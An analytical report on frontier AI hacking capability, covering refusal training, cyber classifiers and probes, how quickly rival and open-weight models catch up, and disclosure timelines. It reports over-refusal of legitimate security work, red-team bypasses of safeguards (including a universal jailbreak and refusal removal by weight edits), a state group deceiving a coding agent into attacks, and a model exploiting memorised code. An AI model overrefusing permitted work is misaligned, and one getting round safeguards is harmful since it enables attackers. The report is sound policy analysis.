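Facts are easier to remove than skills because they appear in fewer places. Few texts mention which FreeBSD compiler setting left some functions without a stack canary, and few programming tasks depend on knowing it. To remove the ability that found the OpenBSD flaw, however, a developer would need a forget set with examples of following a number through several comparisons and noticing when it wraps around. Any retain set for programming would be full of the same reasoning. The two terms in L would then push the same parameters in opposite directions, so the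 model would either keep the skill or get worse at debugging.

Unlearning could also appear to succeed when it has removed only the vocabulary. A model might fail every question about "use-after-free" flaws and still detect that one part of a program reads a record after another part has released it. If a model can search documents while it works, it can also easily recover missing facts, but not the ability to reason about code.

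### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training changes which requests a model will carry out but has little effect on its skill. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored similarly on ExploitGym, although Sol refused nearly all of the advanced security requests OpenAI tried and Cyber carried out nearly all of them.

Refusal training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests about cyber offence, more than any other company's model in Reflection's comparison. Across all subjects, it complied with 87.7 per cent of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8 per cent of legitimate requests that looked suspicious. In one stage of training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent, and a later stage partly reversed both changes. When Reflection increased the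 size of the model it used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, unnecessary refusals fell by almost half, but performance on harmful requests also dropped by 3.1 per cent.

Classifiers are separate programs that monitor a model's conversations and intervene when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic relies on them for Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. The system passes a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user about the switch (The Hacker News, 2026). The cyber classifier covers surveying a target, finding flaws, developing exploits and moving between machines. Dawn's headline, *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, is misleading because the classifiers would be unnecessary if the capability were gone.

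Opus 5 has a two-stage version of this system. A small detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a separate language model helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and gave extra weight to long tasks, because these can enable widespread abuse.

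The overlap between coding and hacking also makes harmful requests hard to recognise. Anthropic's head of product management told Reuters, Dawn's source, that Fable 5 would refuse, for example, to help a student find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic left Fable 5's ProgramBench score out of its system card because the test involves rebuilding a compiled program, which sets off the classifiers. Fable 5's classifier also blocked some purely defensive work. When Anthropic relaxed the rules for Opus 5, it aimed to reduce false alarms on secure coding, fixing known flaws and responding to break-ins.

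Anthropic divides security work into benign use, high-risk dual use and prohibited use. Dual-use work can serve attack or defence. The company's main criterion is whether a skill helps attackers more than defenders. It blocks prohibited work and high-risk dual use for ordinary users, but security professionals can apply for exemptions from some of the blocks.

With Opus 5, Anthropic began allowing everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because people who write software have its source code and attackers often don't. SecurityWeek reports that penetration testing and writing exploits also remain blocked. Both kinds of search require much the same reasoning, so the distinction is based on who usually does each one. Anthropic concedes that this can block someone checking an old program whose source code is lost. It can also help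 attackers search open-source software such as Linux, whose source code they can read as easily as defenders can.

These restrictions have held up fairly well in tests, though not perfectly. The security company Gray Swan made automated attempts to get harmful help with cyber tasks from Beam. Few attempts succeeded, but a persistent search eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Against Opus 5 with its classifiers on, Gray Swan's automated attempts completed none of the test tasks, and testers from another company completed one in about 100 hours. The tests used different tasks, so these results don't show how much protection the classifiers added. A developer can enforce classifiers only on models it runs itself, so they are of little use for open-weight models.

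### Which parts can a developer separate?

Operational tradecraft, such as evading detection, looks like the easiest part to leave out. In Irregular's exercises, Astra was clearly better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at evading detection. General progress doesn't seem to bring much skill at evasion, so a developer that leaves material on it out of training may keep that skill low for some time. Knowledge of particular exploits and defences can also be removed in principle, though Beam's results don't show how much removing it achieves.

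The reasoning that finds vulnerabilities seems inseparable from programming. Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, caused crashes on almost as many open-source targets as Mythos 5. Nobody has shown how to remove that ability from a model while keeping its ability to debug large programs.

Exploit development lies in between, and a developer might be able to limit it without removing much. In the earlier example, an attack of 32 steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of success, works 38 per cent of the time. If four of the steps depend on specialist knowledge, and removing that knowledge cuts their success rate to 50 per cent, the whole attack works less than 3 per cent of the time. The model's coding would hardly suffer. But a stronger general model could work out some of the missing knowledge. If its success rate rose to 80 per cent on those four steps and 99 per cent on the others,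 the attack would work 31 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent before the removal.

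## How soon do rival frontier developers reach the same level?

A developer gains little by keeping its model from attacking software if a competitor's next model can carry out the same attacks. The by-product explanation implies that this will happen soon. If hacking skill follows from general ability, a competitor will gain it through ordinary progress, without having to discover or steal a special method. The leading developers are months apart in general ability, so they should be about as far apart in hacking.

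### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if hacking skill depends on general ability in the same way at every company. If it does, a rival that reaches the leader's general level four months late also reaches the leader's hacking level four months late, even if the skill rises so steeply that it seems to appear suddenly. A steep rise may make the gap in test scores look very large during those four months, but it doesn't lengthen the delay.

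Companies train their models differently, though. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find vulnerabilities. Suppose a rival's model hacks only as well as one of the leader's models with a general score k points lower, and general scores rise by r points a month. Then:

lag in hacking = lag in general ability + k / r

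If a rival is four months behind the leader in general capability, and scores three points lower on hacking than the leader did at the same general level, then at a growth rate of one point a month it is seven months behind in hacking. If the rival trains harder on security than the leader does, the shortfall in points, k, is negative and the hacking lag is less than four months.

A general score also averages many abilities, so a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at long tasks can match the leader's score and still fail at cyberattacks, which depend heavily on long tasks. Finally, the argument assumes that rivals keep training and releasing models at their usual pace.

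### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI tested both on its hardest self-contained exercises, which it rates as expert level. No model could complete these before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* first reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. In AISI's later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The companies' other recent models scored much lower, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4 per cent and Opus 4.7 at 48.6.

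All four figures in that comparison are consistent with 21 tasks run five times each. If AISI calculated them this way, GPT-5.5's lead amounts to three successful runs out of 105. AISI's results for the same model also varied by more than that. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives AISI's result for a pre-release version as 66.7 per cent, plus or minus about 16 points.

The two models were also close on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range. The model starts without login credentials on a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, and both averaged about 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps. Opus 4.5,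 from November 2025, got about as far as an open-weight model that averaged 11.

The counts for GPT-5.5 on this range also differ. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's result for the pre-release version as one success in ten attempts, while AISI's publications reported two successes and later three. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would succeed one, two or three times in ten about 77 per cent of the time, so the differences may be due to chance.

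OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reached a similar level independently. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, because outside biologists began testing pre-release versions on 2 April, five days before Anthropic published anything about Mythos Preview's exploits. OpenAI also probably didn't train on Mythos Preview's output, since Anthropic gave access only to selected partners.

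AISI took the result as a sign that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. The Decoder presents the by-product explanation as AISI's conclusion, while Digital Watch reports AISI as saying that further increases could follow quickly if the skill is a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding. The conditional version is easier to defend, because AISI's tests measure what a model can do, not how it learned to do it. If two companies had each trained their models on attacks, they would also have reached the same level at about the same time.

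Specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a smaller improvement when they questioned GPT-5.5 on finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. They found it only marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released in February.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and many people concluded from the results that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic in 16 days. But AISI later received a stronger version, the same one Anthropic gave its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

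| Test | Early Mythos Preview | April Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench | no score | 29.2% | 26% |

Cooling Tower is a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The early Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck on its office computers before they reached the industrial equipment.

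Epoch AI also blames the choice of tests. Several early comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, and the April version's large lead appeared only on newer, harder ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The April version's lead varied by task. It was only about three points ahead of GPT-5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks with plenty of room for higher scores. Its clearest advantage was in exploit development, which OpenAI had identified as a weakness of GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 worked for days on browsers and other well-defended software and found credible flaws, but it never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI called the main bottleneck "exploit development judgment", meaning deciding which leads deserve more work and turning crashes into something an attacker can control.

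How long OpenAI took to catch up depends on the version and skill being compared. It matched the early version within about two weeks. On Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, the April version's lead over GPT-5.5 corresponds to about four months of ordinary progress, with a wide margin of error.

### Google, Meta and an uneven order

Results from other companies fit the argument less well. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company designed the benchmark because tests of isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real attack and the way each step depends on earlier ones. A model's score is the share of runs in which it completes a whole scenario. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable. The table combines results from Epoch AI's collection, OpenAI's system card, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

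| Model | Developer | Released | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 9% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | 29.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | by June 2026 | 16.6% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | mid-2026 | 28% |

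General ability is a better predictor than release date of how Anthropic's own models rank. Opus 4.8 is newer than Mythos Preview but belongs to a weaker line of models, and it scored lower.

The by-product argument predicts the order between companies less well. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92 per cent and Mythos 88, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. But on CyScenarioBench, Sol was slightly behind Mythos Preview and clearly behind Mythos 5. The blogger doubts that the Terminal-Bench lead reflects Sol's general ability. The argument is hard to test if people can reject a general score after seeing the cyber results.

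Comparing Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, also weakens the argument. Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger at attacks. The two models scored almost the same on short exercises, and GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found in Irregular's tests. So a new generation of a general model can be only slightly better at hacking than the last, at least on some tests.

Gemini 3 Pro may have scored zero mostly because it is older. It came out five months before Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.4, released four months after Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 9 per cent. Muse Spark's score is harder to explain because the model came out one day after Mythos Preview. If Muse Spark was also several months behind in general ability, its score fits the argument that cyber skill is a by-product of general training. If it was close to the leaders, it lacked something specific to hacking or to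 long tasks.

A zero on this test can't be used to measure how far behind a model is, because small gains at each step multiply over a long scenario. OpenAI's score rose from 9 to 26 per cent in less than two months, so a gap of almost 30 points could close fairly quickly.

Google's models did much better on shorter security tasks. In *Cyber Model Arena*, published by the security company Wiz, Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.7 per cent overall, its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47, and Opus 4.6 scored 47.6. Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025. The gap was larger on flaws in code, where Gemini 3 Pro solved 28.8 per cent of tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 49.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 42.9 per cent, closing about two-thirds of that gap in one update.

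### The order since the summer

By July, four released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to a joint assessment by CAISI and AISI (CAISI, 2026). The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The assessment doesn't identify the four models or the number of companies that made them.

OpenAI took the lead on CyScenarioBench in September, when GPT-6 Astra completed 59 per cent of runs and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Irregular had by then reduced the test from 11 scenarios to ten, which barely changed Sol's score. Mythos 5 scored 47.0 per cent in Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5, up from 36.7 in June. Even if Mythos 5 had never solved the dropped scenario, removing it would have raised the score only to about 40 per cent, so Anthropic or Irregular must have changed something else.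 Astra was probably ahead of Mythos 5, but the 12-point gap is only a rough measure of its lead.

OpenAI's own assessments also changed over the summer. A model reaches its Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and turn them into working exploits, including the most severe kinds, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Sol met that standard. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI again named judgement in exploit development as the main bottleneck, although Sol gained controlled access to memory through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only turn into a crash. Astra reached Critical five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

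Recent evidence on Google and Meta is weaker. Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 77.86 per cent, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at 77.98. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 74.58 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max 72.74. Taken at face value, these scores would put all four companies within about five points of one another.

But this leaderboard doesn't separate strong attackers from weaker ones very well. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, scored higher than Opus 5.5. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36 per cent at five cents a test, while Argon cost $5.11. Kimi K3 scored 75.24 per cent, although CAISI and AISI found that it was far behind the leaders at writing exploits. Google and Meta have probably mastered the skills that CyberBench measures. It would take results on a harder test, such as CyScenarioBench, to show whether their models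 can complete long attacks as Astra does. Nobody appears to have published a comparable result on either kind of test for a current xAI model.

### What could slow rivals down

Training compute is the most obvious barrier. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at its Stargate site in Texas. That would keep most companies from training a comparable model, but not Google, Meta or xAI, which run very large data centres of their own. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain the zeros on CyScenarioBench. Running a finished model costs little by comparison. An attempt at The Last Ones using the full 100-million-token allowance cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

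A rival also needs reinforcement learning environments with many varied tasks and programs that reliably check the results. By Anthropic's account, Opus 5 became good at writing exploits without any deliberate practice at cyber tasks, which suggests that a rival could catch up without environments built for attacks. Environments for coding and other long tasks may be harder to do without, but every large developer is already building them to sell coding agents.

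A company may also raise its general scores by methods that do less to improve hacking skill. One candidate is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for that model's weak cyber results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that Kimi K3 has very strong scores on the usual general benchmarks but finds it somewhat brittle. In the formula above, distillation might shorten a rival's lag in general scores while increasing k.

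Autonomy over long tasks is the possible barrier that best fits the published results. Gemini 3 Pro came fairly close to Opus 4.6 on short security tasks but never completed a long scenario. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 cyber ranges, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to persistence. Irregular found that Sol performed worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period or quick decisions.

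AISI warns that when a model stalls on a cyber range, researchers can't tell from the record of its steps whether it lacked the security knowledge for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If rivals' models lack only the ability to keep a long plan going, they should catch up soon, because customers want agents that can work for hours and every developer is trying to build them. A gap in security knowledge could last longer at a company that had decided not to teach it to its models.

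Companies can also choose not to train or release a model. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it improved security, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company suspended internal work with such models wherever that work didn't yet meet its new safeguards. Two weeks is short compared with the five months between Mythos Preview and Astra. A pause by the leader also gives rivals time to catch up unless they pause too.

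Restricting a model's release has more effect on who can use a skill than on which companies have it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but within 16 days anyone could use GPT-5.5, which was about as good at attacks as the early version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's safeguards were meant to block malicious use, but in six hours AISI's testers developed a single method that bypassed them on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

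Developers have since become more cautious. OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to users the White House had approved, and the public version of Astra refuses to create exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their strongest cyber tools for vetted users, so the products businesses can buy are deliberately less capable than what the companies have. Outsiders who judge a company by its public products will therefore tend to notice late that it has caught up.

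## How soon do open-weight models follow, and what is the time in between worth?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Once such a model can attack software as well as a restricted one, restricting access no longer keeps that skill from criminals. Until then, the companies and governments with access to the restricted model can use it to find flaws and fix them first. In July 2026, AISI published a study of how long that interval lasts.

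### What AISI measured

AISI tested GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, two Chinese models that were each possibly the best open-weight model at hacking when released. Each model attempted 70 of AISI's short tasks five times. The easiest tasks required only a technical background, and the eight hardest required at least ten years of security experience. AISI also tested the models on its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It then looked for closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

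| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Closest match on cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 but not V4-Pro, which did worse on the ranges than a model that was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking even when it was new. GLM-5.2's lag matters more because attackers can choose the best open-weight model. The wider gap on long attacks is less certain than the gap on short tasks, because AISI has only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled.

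In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag in cyber skill had been six to ten months. It seems to have shortened since, although two new models are not much evidence for a trend. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI put the gap in general ability between open and closed models at four to eight months. The two gaps are similar, as the by-product explanation would predict.

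Open-weight models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes fails by chance, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

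On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and a week later CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment. K3 averaged 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in February, so by this measure K3 was about five months behind.

K3 was further behind at exploit development. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24, but those scores include credit for partial progress. K3 failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. With a sample of 41, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, well below the leaders' 49. The Last Ones has a planted route, so it requires less exploit development.

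### Had an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview by November?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Adding the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI cautioned against this extrapolation. Its study compared open-weight models with closed models from February or earlier, and it said the results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 did not complete any exploit, which seemed to justify that caution.

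Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after the K3 assessment, and released the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

The best evidence on how soon open-weight models follow comes from ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read users' files if they opened a malicious web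 page. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recounts that Epoch AI used the model to build a similar attack on Firefox.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if customers come to see open-weight models as dangerous, but the US government's estimate is close to Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months earlier was April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

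Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack tasks within two hours in a timed test, against 181 for Mythos 5, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The two-hour limit suggests that the test was ExploitGym. If so, GLM-5.3 was also well behind Mythos Preview, which had written 157 exploits there.

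GLM-5.3 also seems weaker than Mythos Preview at long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, and that it completed three of them at least once. Even if every run of those three succeeded, its average success rate would be only 23 per cent. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of runs on an earlier version of the test, though the scenarios have changed since and the later set may be harder. GLM-5.3's result was still the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

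Memorised code may have raised some of GLM-5.3's scores. When Irregular asked it to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs, code recalled from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that can recall the original code can compare it with the altered version to identify the changes. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Memorised code also can't explain the discovery of the unknown browser flaws.

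By the end of August, an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws in one browser engine. No result published by the end of November appears to show an open-weight model matching it on long attacks. The extrapolation was right about exploiting known flaws, but the date it gave for long attacks was probably too early.

AISI has said that open-weight models comparable in ability to those that solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Adding a lag of four to seven months to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 gives January to April 2027. As with Mythos Preview, this assumes that open-weight developers can repeat an unusually large jump on their usual schedule.

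### How open-weight developers catch up

Open-weight developers can catch up through their own general training. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and added post-training on longer and more varied tasks. Its launch post, quoted in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, called the result "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities". The coding gains look real, since GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, an independent test on difficult software projects, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

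But GLM-5.3's hacking skill was not purely a by-product. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities. Because Z.ai trained it on coding and hacking together, we can't tell from its rapid progress how much each kind of practice contributed.

GLM-5.2 also seems to have lagged less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI rated its general ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. If hacking skill is a by-product of general training, the two lags should be about equal. Security training at Z.ai could explain the difference, but so could errors of a month or two in CAISI's estimates.

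Developers can also catch up by distilling a stronger model, which means training on its answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment, and the claim appears to be unproven. Restricting access to a model makes distillation harder because rivals can't collect its answers. Public models that refuse to write exploits give rivals few exploits to copy, but they still provide many examples of debugging and long programming work. If hacking skill grows out of that work, rivals could still gain much of it through distillation when exploit requests are blocked.

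Published methods also help open-weight developers catch up. Anthropic described the simple scaffold it used with Mythos Preview, ExploitBench is public, and Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6 explains how to turn crash reports into training rewards. A smaller company can also start from another developer's finished weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets others modify and redistribute the model.

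### Why use limits don't survive a download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. It can also improve these safeguards when someone finds a way around them, or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads the weights controls the computer the model runs on and can leave out the monitoring. Refusals are trained into the model, but anyone with the weights can train them away. If a serious problem emerges later, the developer can't recall the copies.

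A company that hosts its own model has a chance to notice misuse, even though it can't prevent all of it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The operators had deceived the model by presenting the attacks as tests of defences, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no AI company would have seen the requests.

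Z.ai tried to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive functions to verified users. It added filters, monitoring and refusal training, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Those limits did little once the weights were public. The model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and the altered version could still do most of its normal work.

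### Four and a half months to fix a flaw

Anthropic's disclosure rules give maintainers about as much time to repair a flaw as open-weight models take to follow. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details of each flaw within 90 plus 45 days (about four and a half months) of reporting it to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of the announcement, that limit fell on 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If a maintainer used the whole period to write a fix, users had about a week to install it before anyone could download a model with similar exploit skill.

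Maintainers had less time than that to fix most flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of its findings, and five months later fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached them. Carlini and colleagues have experts check the most serious findings first, which takes time but keeps maintainers from being overwhelmed by bad reports. Under Anthropic's limit, a flaw reported on 1 July could have stayed unpatched until 13 November, more than two months after GLM-5.3 became public.

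An unpatched flaw is dangerous only if an attacker finds it too. One example suggests this can happen quickly in software that many people examine. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Firefox flaw that OpenAI found with GPT-5.5 during safety tests. Mozilla fixed it two days before the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin, and teams then withdrew five of the six registered attempts on Firefox. Most of those teams had probably been relying on the same flaw. In obscure software, a flaw may stay hidden for much longer.

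A published fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can exploit it until users install the fix. In Anthropic's study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median time between a fix appearing in Firefox's code and the release that delivered it was 19 days. Firefox is a favourable case because it downloads updates automatically. Companies typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their systems.

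Kumari gives an example of how quickly a cheap open-weight model can turn known flaws into an exploit. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. This is one case, on a different browser, but eight hours is less than a fiftieth of 19 days.

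The head start can reduce the number of unknown flaws. It helps an organisation much less if it takes a month to install every update, because each new fix reveals a flaw that attackers can use against it until the update is installed. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* argues that advanced models can find and fix the flaws quickly enough, and that getting the fixes installed on people's machines is the hard part.

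### What companies do with the head start

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that its partners could begin repairs before similar models became widely available. But an understaffed maintainer may struggle to act on a long list of flaws, as curl's experience showed.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme tries to provide some of the missing labour. In June, it launched Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits, whose engineers used GPT-5.5 Cyber on 19 open-source projects. They reproduced each finding, removed duplicates, reassessed its severity and often wrote the fix before involving the maintainer. By the time of the announcement, they had identified hundreds of security issues and projects had accepted dozens of patches, so repairs were well behind discovery even with this help.

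One result from the same programme suggests a defence that doesn't depend on a head start. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and programmers had introduced three of them only days before Google fixed them. If developers use models to search every change for flaws before it reaches users, attackers will have fewer flaws to find. Carlini and colleagues expect this kind of use to give defenders the advantage in the long run, although attackers could benefit more during the transition.

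Daybreak also divides users into tiers and reserves OpenAI's most capable cyber models for registered organisations. Such limits work only while the weights stay secret. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, it strengthened the encryption and protection of its model weights, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If someone stole and published those weights, the interval would end at once, however far behind open-weight developers were.

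### What governments do with it

According to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring the use of advanced models for cyber defence across the public sector, partly because tests in artificial environments reveal a limited amount about real ones.

After Astra solved Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asked organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It advised them to disconnect services that don't need the internet, take old systems that can't be maintained offline and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of this was new. The advice suits the attacks seen so far, which Woodward and Rogoyski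 say have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

The United States went further and restricted access by nationality. In June 2026, its Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

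An export rule of this kind can keep an American model from foreign attackers, but it has no effect on a Chinese model that people can download. The rule's value therefore also shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

### Is it worth holding a model back?

The case for restricted release is that defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up. Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws in April 2026, so an attacker who received GLM-5.3 in August could no longer use those flaws against an updated browser. Restricting a model is also easier to reverse than releasing its weights, because a company can release a restricted model later but can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

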